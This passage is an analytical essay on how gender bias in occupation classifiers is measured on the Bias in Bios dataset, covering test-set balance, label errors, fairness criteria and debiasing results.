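The same classifier can get a different score if researchers test it on different people or label the same people differently. Unlike several other measures, the average absolute gap hardly depends on how many women and men each occupation has in the test set. It depends much more on which occupations researchers include and whether the labels are correct.

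### One classifier, three test sets

Orgad and Belinkov trained a RoBERTa classifier on the original training data and scored it on three versions of the test data. The first kept the original numbers of women and men. The other two made those numbers equal in each occupation, one by repeating biographies (oversampling) and the other by discarding some (subsampling).

The measures compared include precision, which is the share of the women (or men) labelled "nurse" who really are nurses. The last three measures in the table, separation, independence and sufficiency, compare whole distributions. Separation measures departures from equalized odds, and independence measures departures from demographic parity. Sufficiency compares the true occupations of men and women who were given the same label.

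| Measure | Original | Oversampled | Subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within an occupation: sum of gaps | 2.35 | 2.41 | 2.38 |
| Accuracy within an occupation: correlation with women's share | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Precision: sum of gaps | 1.87 | 2.59 | 3.69 |
| Precision: correlation with women's share | 0.71 | −0.80 | −0.89 |
| Separation | 2.27 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Sufficiency | 1.94 | 0.74 | 9.15 |
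| Independence | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Dividing the sums in the first row by 28 gives average gaps of 8.4, 8.6 and 8.5 points. These differences are tiny compared with the variation between training runs. Orgad and colleagues, whose earlier study this experiment extends, found that the same sum had a standard deviation of 0.26 between runs. But the sum of the precision gaps nearly doubled under subsampling, and its correlation with women's share changed sign.

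Rebalancing the test set has little effect on accuracy within an occupation, because that accuracy is calculated separately for each gender. If the classifier is correct for 90% of female nurses, it will be correct for roughly 90% of any random selection of them, and for exactly 90% if every female nurse is repeated three times.

Precision depends on how many people from each occupation the test set contains, because the women a classifier labels "nurse" include both nurses and women from other occupations. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of female nurses and 70% of male nurses correctly, and also labels 10% of female physicians and 4% of male physicians "nurse". The test set has 500 physicians of each gender.

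| Test set | Female nurses | Male nurses | Women's precision | Men's precision | Precision gap (points) | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 | 100 | 94.2% | 77.8% | +16.4 | +20 |
| Oversampled | 900 | 900 | 94.2% | 96.9% | −2.7 | +20 |
| Subsampled | 100 | 100 | 64.3% | 77.8% | −13.5 | +20 |

In the original test set, real nurses far outnumber the 50 female physicians wrongly labelled as nurses. Subsampling keeps those 50 errors but only 90 correctly labelled female nurses. Orgad and Belinkov explain their reversal in the same way. They say the classifier assigns women to nursing too readily, and a balanced test set makes this easier to see because it has fewer female nurses for whom that guess is correct.

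The two balanced test sets also differ because subsampling shrinks the occupations dominated by one gender. A test set with a quarter of the biographies has about three female professors for every female nurse. Subsampling raises that ratio to about 31, while oversampling raises it only to about four. After subsampling, errors on professors can therefore far outweigh errors on nurses.

The two studies report conflicting precision figures. Orgad and colleagues also used a subsampled test set, and their results for the other measures closely match the last column of the first table. But they report a precision correlation of +0.40 instead of −0.89, and a sum of 0.015 instead of 3.69. A sum of 0.015 would mean an average precision gap of 0.05 percentage points, which is not believable when some occupations have only a few dozen people of each gender, so the later study's figures are more plausible.

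Rebalancing the test set sharply reduced separation, even though separation compares people in the same occupation and so seems as if it should also stay stable. This is at least partly because Orgad and Belinkov compared each gender with everyone in the occupation, rather than women with men. In nursing, that combined group is mostly women, so men differ from it more than women do. In a balanced test set, the combined group lies midway between the two.

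Independence fell simply because balancing gave women and men the same mix of occupations. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) uses a measure of this kind, total variation distance, to test 16 small open language models. Each model chooses an occupation for each of 30,000 biographies drawn at random from the test data. The distance is the largest gap, over all sets of occupations, between the share of women and the share of men that the model puts in the set. Nurses, dietitians, paralegals, teachers and physicians make up about 29% of the women in Bias in Bios and 14% of the men, so a perfect classifier would score at least 15 points. SmolLM2-1.7B got a lower, and so better, score of 13.3 even though it was right about only 28.7% of people, fewer than if it had always answered "professor".

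Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced test sets because, they argue, data for measuring bias should be as unbiased as possible. Balancing has little benefit for the average absolute gap, and both ways of doing it have drawbacks. Subsampling would leave about 72 dietitians, 53 DJs and 34 rappers of each gender, which would make the gaps noisier. Oversampling would repeat each of the 34 female rappers about nine times, which would make the test set look larger without adding any information.

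The right test set for measuring precision depends on the question. A balanced test set helps to show what the classifier has learned about gender. A recruiter who wants to know what share of the women labelled "nurse" are nurses needs a test set with the same mix of people as the pool they will search.

The correlation with women's share also depends on whether that share comes from the biographies or from the labour market. Orgad and colleagues normally used the training data. When they used US labour statistics instead, they had to drop six occupations that had no match, and the link they had found between this correlation and the gender information inside the model disappeared. The share of women in text can differ considerably from their share in the workforce. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) found that the share of women implied by a language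 model before any fine-tuning was higher than the official figure in nearly all of 84 occupations.

### Which occupations count

Bansal and colleagues left out occupations dominated by one gender to "minimise bias due to the dataset". This tends to lower the score, as a minimum cell size does. It also removes the occupations where the worry is strongest that a classifier will shrink the minority gender's share.

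Testing only on the more gender-balanced occupations could make the average gap much smaller. Suppose each occupation's gap were exactly proportional to how far its gender split is from even. With the gender shares in Bias in Bios, the average gap over the 17 most balanced occupations would then be 42% lower than the average over all 28, so a classifier that scored 7.0 on the full list would score 4.0 on the shorter one.

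Real gaps follow women's share of an occupation less closely than that. Bansal and colleagues' English score was no lower than the scores from all 28 occupations, but their classifier was also less accurate, and they may have had fewer biographies per occupation. Their score therefore can't show whether their classifier treated men and women more equally than the others did.

The result also depends on when researchers remove an occupation. Dropping it only from the final average leaves the other gaps unchanged, but dropping it before training can change them because the classifier has fewer wrong answers to choose from. Without nurses on the list, for example, it can no longer misclassify a female physician as a nurse, so the gap among physicians may shrink. To avoid this, researchers can train on the full list and report two averages, one for all occupations and one for the balanced ones.

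No such adjustment can add people who have no biography on the web. The 28 occupations are mostly professional or creative, and none of them are cleaners, drivers or carers. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in a much larger collection, the self-descriptions on the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites. The most common family of occupations among individuals there was arts, design, entertainment, sports and media. A score from web biographies is therefore weak evidence of gender bias in a classifier that sorts applicants for warehouse work.

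### Errors in the gender labels

De-Arteaga and colleagues give no error rate for the gender labels they took from pronouns. A program could assign the wrong gender if, for example, a short biography says more about a colleague than about its subject.

Random errors make the gaps look smaller. Let a be the share of people labelled as women who are really men, and b the share of people labelled as men who are really women. If the errors have nothing to do with whether the classifier is right, then

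measured gap = (1 − a − b) × true gap

Even a few wrong gender labels can greatly shrink the measured gap in an occupation where one gender is far more common. Suppose the labels are wrong for 1% of women and 1% of men. Among professors, whose numbers are fairly even, the gap shrinks by about 2%. In a test set containing a quarter of the data, there are 4,316 female nurses and 435 male nurses. About 43 of the women would be labelled as men. They would make up 9% of the nurses labelled as men, and the gap would shrink by about 9%. With a 5% error rate, it would shrink by 35%.

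Researchers can fix this problem by checking the biographies of the rarer gender in each one-sided occupation, where labelling errors distort the accuracy gap most, rather than a random sample of all the biographies. The test set has only a few hundred people labelled as male nurses and fewer than a hundred labelled as male dietitians.

### People who are neither men nor women

A more accurate program would still sort everyone into two groups. In *Social Norm Bias*, Cheng and colleagues tried to include other people by searching for biographies with pronouns such as "they", "xe" and "hir". Because "they" usually refers to several people, the researchers read a sample of 2,000 biographies containing it to find the ones about an individual. The occupation with the most such biographies was professor, which had 21, compared with 10,677 that used "she". With 21 people, one prediction changes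 the accuracy by almost five percentage points, and the other 27 occupations have even fewer biographies.

A third group would also require a new definition of the gap, such as the highest of the three accuracies minus the lowest. Results for men and women can't replace results for the third group. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021) examined how strongly BERT associates various pronouns with groups of occupations, and concluded that the biases found for "he" and "she" do not carry over meaningfully to all genders. BERT also distinguished the singular "they" from the plural "they" less well than it distinguished "he" from the plural "they".

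Later work avoids the shortage of biographies of non-binary people by testing how language models handle pronouns. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) combines several such tests into one score, covering neutral pronouns and newer ones. Someone could similarly replace the pronouns in the existing biographies with "they" or "xe" and count how many predicted occupations change. Like swapping "he" and "she", this would show how a classifier responds to the pronouns but not how accurate it is on non-binary people. It would be impossible on scrubbed biographies, which have no pronouns to replace.

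### One title per person

Each biography has one job title as its correct answer, but many people could truthfully use more than one. In the *AboutMe* collection, Lucy and colleagues found at least one social role on 77.7% of individuals' pages, and those pages named 5.5 roles on average. The typical number of occupations is lower, because roles also include "mother" and "atheist", and a few long lists raise the average. Still, the finding suggests that one title per person is a considerable simplification.

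The collection method adds to the problem. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed duplicates only within an occupation, so a musician who is "a composer" on one website and "a DJ" on another could appear twice, with a different label each time. The search pattern, as they describe it, would also match a sentence that calls someone "a model employee".

Some of the 28 labels overlap by definition. Surgeons are physicians, and yoga teachers are teachers. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) studied five medical occupations from Bias in Bios. Their best model had an F1 score of 0.98 for dentists but only 0.80 for physicians. They also asked people to mark the words that justified each label in 100 biographies, and these annotators agreed most on dentists and least on physicians. Every dentist's biography in that sample contained a word such as "dental". Only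 half of the physicians' biographies contained "medical" or "medicine", and these words fit the other four occupations too.

Overlapping labels can inflate a gap. Suppose a classifier's predictions for 100 female and 100 male surgeons are as follows:

| Predicted label | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 70 | 90 |
| Physician | 20 | 5 |
| Nurse | 10 | 5 |

The gap is 20 points when only "surgeon" counts as correct. If "physician" also counts, the classifier is right about 90 women and 95 men, and the gap falls to five points. Anyone who has kept the predictions can run this check without retraining the classifier. The smaller figure is not necessarily better, because a hospital searching for surgeons will still miss the 20 women labelled "physician", even though that label is true.

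Errors in the occupation labels can create an accuracy gap even when the classifier is equally accurate for men and women. For example, a classifier might recognise 80% of real surgeons of either gender and never label anyone else a surgeon. If 10% of the women and 5% of the men listed as surgeons in the test set have other jobs, its measured accuracy is 72% for women and 76% for men.

Researchers could reduce these problems, but not remove them entirely, by merging labels, allowing several correct answers or checking titles by hand, because some people have no single occupation. De-Arteaga and colleagues use Bill Gates's Wikipedia biography to illustrate how their neural network works. The biography describes him as a business magnate, investor, author and philanthropist. None of these is among the 28 options, and the network predicted "software engineer".

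### Translated and collected biographies

Bansal and colleagues describe removing the names and pronouns from the English biographies before translating them into Hindi, Bengali and Telugu.

Translation can put gender markers back into a text. Hindi verbs often agree with the subject, so "works" is "kaam karta hai" for a man and "kaam karti hai" for a woman. If "he" or "she" has been removed from the English sentence, the translation still needs one of these endings. The software has only the remaining English words to go on, so the ending adds no new information about the person's gender, but it can turn a faint hint into an obvious marker. Orgad and colleagues found that among nurses, "midwife" pointed to women and "emergency" and "forces" to men. If such words led to feminine verbs in one biography and masculine verbs in another, a classifier could easily learn to associate nurses with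 feminine verbs.

The order of the two steps therefore matters. If someone translated first and then deleted the pronouns, the verb endings would still reveal the gender of the English pronouns. The risk is much smaller in Bengali, which also uses the same pronoun for men and women, so translation would hide the gender of any English pronoun that the filter had missed.

Translation also loses information about people's work, or at least makes it harder to use. The English classifier was right about 66.9% of the men and 70.1% of the women. In the three other languages, accuracy was six to nine points lower for men and seven to eleven points lower for women. The cause may be poor translations or poorer word embeddings for those languages. Translating the biographies back into English and testing the English classifier on them would help separate these two causes.

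Zhao and colleagues instead collected texts that people had published in Spanish, French and German. They used software that recognises names in each language and searched for both the masculine and feminine forms of each job title. Unlike translations, these texts show how people describe themselves in those languages.

Labeling gender by pronoun works better in English than in Spanish or French. Spanish speakers usually leave out "he" and "she", and the Spanish "su" means "his" or "her". French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner. Many biographies in these languages may therefore have few pronouns that identify the subject's gender, and the biographies that do have them may not be typical.

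Scrubbing is less thorough in Spanish than in English, because a scrubbed Spanish biography can still call its subject "licenciada" (a female graduate) or "licenciado" (a male one). A classifier can therefore often infer a person's gender from the grammar in Spanish, whereas in English it has to rely on subtler clues.

The occupations also differ, and only eleven appear in all four languages' lists. The French list has no professors, who are by far the largest group in English. The Spanish list has both "lawyer" and "attorney", and both "doctor" and "physician", so a classifier can lose accuracy by choosing the wrong synonym. When Zhao and colleagues tested transferring a classifier from one language to another, they selected occupations common to all the languages and made the distributions similar by hand. They did not do this for the single-language scores, so a higher score in French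 than in Spanish may reflect the list of occupations rather than the language.

Translated biographies avoid that difficulty because the people, occupations and gender labels are the same in every language, so we can use them to test whether a classifier's gap changes when only the language does. They can't show how large the gap would be for people who write about themselves in Hindi, Bengali or Telugu. To measure that, somebody would have to find or commission biographies written in those languages.

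## What equal accuracy does not guarantee

Even if a classifier's true accuracy gap between men and women were zero in all 28 occupations, it could still be wrong about most people, for example if it labeled everyone a professor. Its mistakes could also harm women more than men.

### Equality at a lower level

If a classifier is 90% accurate for one gender and 70% accurate for the other, the gap closes whether the higher accuracy falls to 70% or the lower one rises to 90%. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call it levelling down when the better-served group is made worse off purely to make the groups equal.

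Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that equalising accuracy can lower men's accuracy because of the way developers choose models. A requirement of equal accuracy doesn't specify the level, so developers usually pick the most accurate classifier that meets it. Suppose a classifier labels people "surgeon" when it gives them a probability above 50%, its probabilities are reliable, and it misses a larger share of female surgeons than of male ones. Accepting a woman at 45% lowers the chance of a correct decision by only 10 percentage points, from 55% to 45%. Accepting a woman at 25% lowers it by 50 points. Rejecting a man at 55% lowers it by 10. The most accurate way to close the gap is therefore usually to accept borderline women and reject borderline men. Mittelstadt and colleagues saw this pattern when they used Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, to equalise true positive rates in predicting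 income from US census data. The women's rate rose and the men's fell.

Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023), in *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, looked for the same problem in Bias in Bios. They required a debiasing method to shrink the gap substantially without lowering accuracy for the gender that started with the lower accuracy. A stricter version also requires that accuracy not fall for the other gender.

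One of the methods they tested was meant to enforce equal opportunity. Judged by the gaps alone, it helped. The root-mean-square gap fell from 15.7 points to 12.0, and their results for the separate occupations imply that the average absolute gap fell from 11.6 to 8.3. But overall accuracy fell from 80.6% to 73.4% on women and from 78.7% to 71.4% on men. These are some of the results, averaged over five runs:

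| Occupation | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after | Size of gap, before | Size of gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 36.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% | 40.2% | 26.2 | 3.3 |
| Nurse | 80.5% | 69.9% | 70.4% | 69.9% | 10.1 | 0.2 |
| Teacher | 59.0% | 36.7% | 45.4% | 34.5% | 13.6 | 2.1 |
| Yoga teacher | 67.6% | 54.6% | 43.4% | 55.6% | 24.2 | 2.0 |
| Psychologist | 65.3% | 48.4% | 62.3% | 73.7% | 3.0 | 25.3 |

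Accuracy fell for both genders in 18 of the 28 occupations and rose for both in none. The method met the two basic conditions in at most eight occupations and the stricter version in none. Surgeons are among the eight because accuracy for women did not fall, but the gap narrowed almost entirely because the method missed more men. In a test set containing a quarter of the full data, with 506 female and 2,909 male surgeons, the method would correctly identify about four more women and 645 fewer men.

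The female surgeons who appear in a search might still benefit, because they would face fewer competitors for the same job. Women's share of the surgeons found would rise from 9.2% to 13.8%, close to their true share of 14.8%. But the hospital would find a third fewer surgeons, and its results would still miss 63% of the female surgeons. In cancer screening, the example that Mittelstadt and colleagues use, patients don't compete with each other, so missing more cancers in white patients doesn't help Black patients.

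Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring a minimum performance for every group instead of limiting the difference between groups. A minimum accuracy of 60% would have exposed the surgeons' result, since accuracy for women was far below that both before and after.

### Where the errors go

The average absolute gap weights all errors equally. Labelling a surgeon "physician" counts the same as labelling one "nurse", even though surgeons are physicians.

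Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, re-created the biography dataset and identified three pairs of occupations that their classifiers often confused: attorney and paralegal, surgeon and physician, and professor and teacher. They point out that mistaking a female attorney for a paralegal is very different from mistaking a male paralegal for an attorney. The first error understates the woman's qualifications, and the second overstates the man's.

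Cheng and colleagues mention that Twitter users objected when Google's search results called famous women scientists teachers but labelled their male peers correctly. If Google had mislabelled the same share of the men as engineers, the accuracy gap would have been zero, but much of the complaint would still apply.

The average absolute gap also does not show which labels the classifier assigns too often, because it counts each error only under the person's true occupation. A classifier with no accuracy gaps could wrongly label far more women than men "nurse" if the men's errors were spread over other labels.

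Comparing false positive rates would reveal this. For nurses, the gap is the share of female non-nurses whom the classifier labels "nurse" minus the same share for men. Orgad and colleagues added up the sizes of these gaps over the 28 occupations for a RoBERTa classifier and got 0.08, an average of about 0.3 percentage points. Accuracy gaps for a similar classifier averaged about 8.5 points, but the smaller false positive gap can affect more people because it applies to everyone outside the occupation. Among 40,000 women who are not surgeons, 0.3 points is about 115 people, while 8.5 points of 506 female surgeons is 43.

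### Independence and sufficiency

Independence and sufficiency, which came up earlier, cover some of what equal accuracy leaves out. Independence is the same as demographic parity, and sufficiency means that women and men given the same label have the same mix of true occupations. With Y for the true occupation and Ŷ for the predicted one, the standards are:

- Equal accuracy: P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, woman) = P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, man)
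- Independence: P(Ŷ = y | woman) = P(Ŷ = y | man)
- Sufficiency: P(Y = y | Ŷ = k, woman) = P(Y = y | Ŷ = k, man), for every occupation y and label k

A hypothetical group has 100 women (20 surgeons and 80 nurses) and 100 men (80 surgeons and 20 nurses). A classifier correctly identifies the occupation of 90% of the people of each gender in each occupation.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons labelled "surgeon" | 18 of 20 | 72 of 80 |
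| Nurses labelled "surgeon" | 8 of 80 | 2 of 20 |
| Everyone labelled "surgeon" | 26 of 100 | 74 of 100 |
| Real surgeons among those labelled "surgeon" | 69% | 97% |

Accuracy is equal for both genders, but independence fails (26% of women are labelled "surgeon", against 74% of men) and so does sufficiency (the label is correct for 69% of the women who receive it, against 97% of the men). A recruiter who checked the results would find that 31% of the women labelled "surgeon" were nurses, compared with 3% of the men, and might reasonably start to trust the label less for women. Like any measure of precision, these percentages depend on the mix of surgeons and nurses in the pool.

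No classifier could meet all three standards here. Suppose that independence and sufficiency both held. To calculate the share of surgeons among women, we can multiply the share of women who receive each label by the share of those women who are surgeons, then add the results. For each label, the first share would be the same for men because of independence, and the second because of sufficiency. Women and men would then have the same share of surgeons, but the actual shares are 20% for women and 80% for men. The same argument works for any occupation in which the shares differ.

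Equal accuracy can hold alongside one of the others, but with two occupations the price is high. Let t be the share of surgeons whom the classifier labels "surgeon", f the share of nurses whom it labels "surgeon", and π the share of surgeons within a gender. If t and f are the same for women and men, the share of a gender labelled "surgeon" is

πt + (1 − π)f = f + π(t − f)

Since π differs between women and men, independence requires t = f. The classifier would then label nurses as surgeons at the same rate as it labels surgeons correctly, so its labels would be useless. Sufficiency would require the classifier to be always right or always wrong. With 28 occupations, there are more ways to satisfy either criterion, because equal accuracy doesn't determine which wrong labels the classifier gives, but independence and sufficiency still can't both hold.

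We have to choose between the standards based on how the classifier will be used. Orgad and colleagues make the same point about gaps in accuracy, false positives and precision, which they describe as different facets of bias.

### A measure that needs no correct answers

One practical attraction of independence is that anyone can check it without knowing people's true occupations. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, the October 2026 study of 16 open language models mentioned earlier, takes advantage of this. It is about choosing between models while cases arrive one at a time. The gap estimate can change as soon as a model answers, but the accuracy estimate has to wait for the correct answer. The study's measure, the total variation distance between the predictions for women and men, can be calculated as

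½ Σ_y |P(Ŷ = y | woman) − P(Ŷ = y | man)|

| Model | Accuracy | Distance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 13.9% | 24.3 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 28.7% | 13.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8% | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.8% | 20.7 |
| Gemma2-9B | 74.6% | 23.5 |

The distance reflects both real differences between women's and men's occupations and differences that come from the model's errors. In the example with 200 surgeons and nurses, a perfect classifier would score 60 points, the classifier that is 90% accurate scores 48, and one that guessed by tossing a coin would score zero. Errors unrelated to gender lower the score by making the real differences look smaller, while errors that follow gender stereotypes usually raise it.

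SmolLM2-360M and Gemma2-9B have nearly the same distance, but for different reasons. Gemma2-9B labels three in four people correctly, so much of its distance probably reflects their real occupations. SmolLM2-360M labels only one in seven correctly. Those correct labels can account for at most 15 of the 24 points in its distance, and the rest must come from errors that differ between women and men.

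Using the distance to choose a model can favor one with very low accuracy. The study ranks models by accuracy minus λ times the distance, where λ is the weight the user puts on fairness. If λ is above about 5.1, meaning the user would give up more than 5.1 points of accuracy to reduce the distance by one point, SmolLM2-1.7B, a model with very low accuracy, ranks first of the 16. This doesn't undermine the study's comparison of selection methods, for which the biographies are one test case, but we can't tell from its figures which of the 16 models treats equally qualified women and men most equally.

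### Differences among women

An accuracy gap compares two averages, so it can be zero even when accuracy varies widely among women in the same occupation. For example, a classifier might correctly identify 80% of male surgeons and 80% of female surgeons. If half of the women have biographies that resemble men's, it could identify 95% of that half and only 65% of the other half.

Cheng and colleagues looked for such differences in Bias in Bios:

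1. They trained a separate model to predict a person's gender from a scrubbed biography, weighting women and men equally within each occupation. It was right 68% of the time. They used its output as a score for how closely a biography follows feminine norms.
2. Within each occupation, they took only the women and calculated the rank correlation between this score and the probability that the occupation classifier gave to the woman's true occupation. A negative result means that women with more masculine biographies get higher probabilities.
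3. They correlated these 28 results with women's share of each occupation. A high value means that the classifier favours masculine writing in male-dominated occupations and feminine writing in female-dominated ones.

They then closed the accuracy gaps by giving women and men different thresholds. The root-mean-square gap became zero for all three kinds of classifier, but the correlations from the third step did not disappear:

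| Classifier | Correlation | Correlation without occupation-related words |
|---|---|---|
| Based on which words occur | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Based on averaged word embeddings | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| BERT | 0.46 | −0.04 |

Changing the thresholds could not change the first column. With a lower threshold for women, the classifier correctly identifies more female surgeons, but it still ranks them in the same order, with the more masculine biographies first. The important result is that the correlations were already high before the thresholds changed.

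Some of this correlation may be harmless. "Computer" leans slightly masculine in these biographies, but it is also a legitimate clue that someone is a software engineer. Cheng and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with gender models that ignored words related to each occupation. The pattern weakened for the two simpler classifiers and disappeared for BERT. The evidence that a classifier favors women who write like men is thus fairly good for the simpler classifiers and weak for BERT. The correlations also don't measure the size of the effect, so we can't tell from them how many women lose a correct label.

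Reducing this kind of bias can conflict with closing the accuracy gaps. For the two simpler classifiers, adversarial learning, a training method that penalises predictions that reveal gender, gave the lowest correlations (0.41 and 0.55) but the largest root-mean-square gaps of any method tested (14 and 15 points).

### From a score to harm in use

A low score on any of these measures is useful only if it goes with less harm when people use the model. Lum and colleagues found little sign of such a link when they compared contrived tests with more natural uses. In the contrived test, they gave a language model a fragment such as "accountant is" for each of 40 occupations and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next. In the natural uses, they had models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users and exercises for people learning English, and recorded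 the gender of the characters.

Neutrality, one of the three metrics, resembles the average absolute gap. It is the absolute difference between the male and female shares for each occupation, averaged over occupations. Across seven models, neutrality in the contrived test had rank correlations of −0.07, −0.25 and 0.18 with neutrality in the three natural uses. The nine correlations for all three metrics ranged from −0.39 to 0.57 and averaged 0.12.

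With only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. It also measured which gender a model writes about, not how accurately it classifies women and men, and it did not measure effects on people. The results are a good reason not to assume that a benchmark score predicts harm, but the study did not test the average absolute gap.

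In an experiment by Peng and colleagues, crowd workers saw eight biographies and had to select the four people in a named occupation. The other four people were in an occupation that classifiers often confuse with it, and each group had two women and two men. Some workers chose alone, and others saw recommendations from a neural network, a simpler word-based classifier or a random process.

Averaged over six occupations, the neural network selected 85% of the right people on its own and the word-based classifier 83%. Crowd workers selected 58% on their own, 66% with the neural network's recommendations and 72% with the word-based classifier's, so the slightly less accurate classifier helped them more. Some models reduced the gender gap in the workers' selections and others increased it. Peng and colleagues link these results to how readily people followed each model's recommendations, which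 no test of the classifier alone can measure. Professional recruiters might rely on such recommendations more or less than crowd workers do.

### Why equal accuracy is still worth measuring

The best defence of the measure is that it captures one harm that is unusually hard to put right, which is qualified people being overlooked. A hospital searching for surgeons will read the biographies it finds, so it can quickly rule out a nurse mislabelled "surgeon". But it won't see the biography of a surgeon whom the classifier labelled as something else, and she is unlikely to learn that she was left out. Cheng and colleagues count making members of an occupation invisible as a harm in itself, apart from any jobs they lose.

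Independence and equal precision protect a female surgeon less directly than equal accuracy does. Independence ignores who really is a surgeon. The classifier can be equally precise for men and women even if it finds 90% of male surgeons and 30% of female ones, because it may label people as surgeons only when their biographies leave no doubt.

Mittelstadt and colleagues regard equal opportunity as a helpful warning when people use it for diagnosis, but they object to using it to decide which model to deploy, since that encourages levelling down. A large gap that chance can't explain means the classifier misses people of one gender more often, which is worth investigating whatever the other measures show.

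How much weight the accuracy gap deserves depends on how the labels are used. The case for relying on it is stronger for a search tool whose results a recruiter reads than for a site that publishes the labels next to people's names, where no recruiter can catch a wrong label before the public sees it. A female surgeon whom the site labels a nurse has reason to complain even if the site mislabels just as many men, so the company should also check which wrong labels women and men receive.

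## What the measure has shown about attempts to remove bias

Researchers have used the average absolute gap mostly to test methods for reducing gender bias. In four studies between 2019 and 2022, they used it, or the sum of the same gaps, to test two kinds of method. Changing the word embeddings had small or uncertain effects, except when the change made "he" and "she" indistinguishable. Balancing the numbers of men and women in the training data worked better, but most of the improvement disappeared when researchers retrained the classifier's last layer on the original data. In studies from 2026, researchers investigate similar questions about language models.

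### Debiasing word embeddings can widen the gap

Prost and colleagues tested what was then the standard method for debiasing word embeddings. Bolukbasi and others had introduced this method in 2016. It takes pairs of words such as "he" and "she" and finds the direction in which they differ. It then removes this gender direction from neutral words such as "nurse", so they lie no closer to "he" than to "she". Words that are gendered by definition keep their gender.

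They also tried a variant called strong debiasing, which removes the gender direction from every word's embedding. The two words in each gendered pair, such as "he" and "she", then have the same embedding, so the classifier can't tell them apart. After training each occupation classifier, they trained a simpler classifier to predict people's gender from the occupation classifier's internal representation of their biographies.

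| Embeddings | Occupation accuracy | Average absolute gap (points) | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8% | 9.1 | 86% |
| Original, with scrubbed biographies | 80.4% | 7.0 | 68% |
| Standard debiasing | 80.7% | 11.9 | 88% |
| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 6.9 | 66% |

Standard debiasing increased the gap from 9.1 to 11.9, or by 31%, although the paper's text gives the increase as 20%.

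Prost and colleagues explain this by measuring how far each word lies along the gender direction and averaging over the words in a biography. With the original embeddings, the averages for men and women overlap heavily, because about 95% of the words are neutral and their small, irregular gender components obscure the effect of words like "she". Standard debiasing sets the neutral words' components to zero, so only the gendered words affect the averages, which then clearly separate men from women.

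This is probably only part of the explanation. The classifier reads a biography word by word, so it doesn't depend on the average, and its representation already revealed gender 86% of the time before debiasing. A rise to 88% seems small compared with a 31% larger gap. The paper also gives only one result per method. If its scores varied between runs as much as Orgad and colleagues' did, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 1.3 points. An increase of 2.8 points is therefore fairly good evidence of harm, and there is no sign that standard debiasing helped.

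A further test shows why strong debiasing did better. Removing the gender direction from every word, without making the pairs identical, left a gap of 10.3 points. Making the pairs identical without removing the direction left 8.0, and doing both left 6.9. Most of the benefit seems to come from hiding the difference between "he" and "she", which scrubbing also does by deleting them. Strong debiasing and scrubbing left almost the same gap, but strong debiasing lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and scrubbing lowered it by 1.4.

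### Aligning embeddings across languages

Zhao and colleagues changed the embeddings of biographies that they had already scrubbed, so they had less bias left to remove. They studied alignment, which moves one language's embeddings into another language's space so that words lie close to their translations. English is the usual target. They expected less bias if the target was a language with grammatical gender, such as Spanish, or English embeddings that had already been debiased.

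The table gives the average absolute gap in points. For English biographies, the fourth column refers to the debiased English embeddings themselves.

| Biographies | Original embeddings | Aligned to English | Debiased English | Aligned to another language with grammatical gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.26 | – | 6.09 | 5.87 to 6.72 |
| Spanish | 6.56 | 7.13 | 5.61 | 4.32 to 5.51 |
| German | 10.42 | 15.41 | 6.54 | 9.51 to 10.43 |
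| French | 11.58 | 12.96 | 10.84 | 11.23 to 12.07 |

The results go in the expected direction in 14 of the 16 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than 16 independent results would be, because all the comparisons within a language use the same starting score. If the training run with the original English embeddings happened to produce a high score, all four alternatives would look better. Zhao and colleagues give no intervals or repeated runs, and the English scores fell by only 0.5 to 1.4 points.

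The largest change in the table, from 10.42 to 15.41 in German, may come from very few people. The German test set is so small that alignment to English increased the number of correct predictions by only three for women and five for men. If the average covers 14 occupations, eight changed predictions for women could account for the whole increase.

Bansal and colleagues later provided a partial check by aligning English, Hindi, Bengali and Telugu embeddings with one another. The gap was larger with the aligned embeddings than with the original ones in ten of twelve cases, including five of the six alignments to Hindi or Telugu, which they class as rich in gender. Their results therefore don't support aligning to such a language as a way to reduce the gap. They do find that Hindi and Telugu are better targets than English and Bengali, and their scores are consistent with this for three of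 the four languages. The exception is Telugu biographies, for which English was the best target.

### Moving a classifier to another language

Zhao and colleagues also trained classifiers in one language, then trained them further on 20% of the biographies in another. One classifier transferred from English to Spanish had an average absolute gap of 2.83 points, but it was right about only 41.7% of people. Multilingual BERT was right about 66.6% after the same transfer, with a gap of 5.48 points, which Zhao and colleagues count as higher bias. Yet multilingual BERT was right about 65.7% of the women, compared with 42.3% for the other classifier, so women would be better off with multilingual BERT despite its larger gap.

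To separate the effect of the embeddings from that of the training data, the researchers balanced the data by repeating biographies of the less common gender in each occupation. The gap rose in eight of the twelve transfers that the paper reports both with and without balancing. For the classifier transferred from English to Spanish, it rose from 2.83 to 7.97 points. Balancing should have reduced the gap if unequal numbers were causing part of it.

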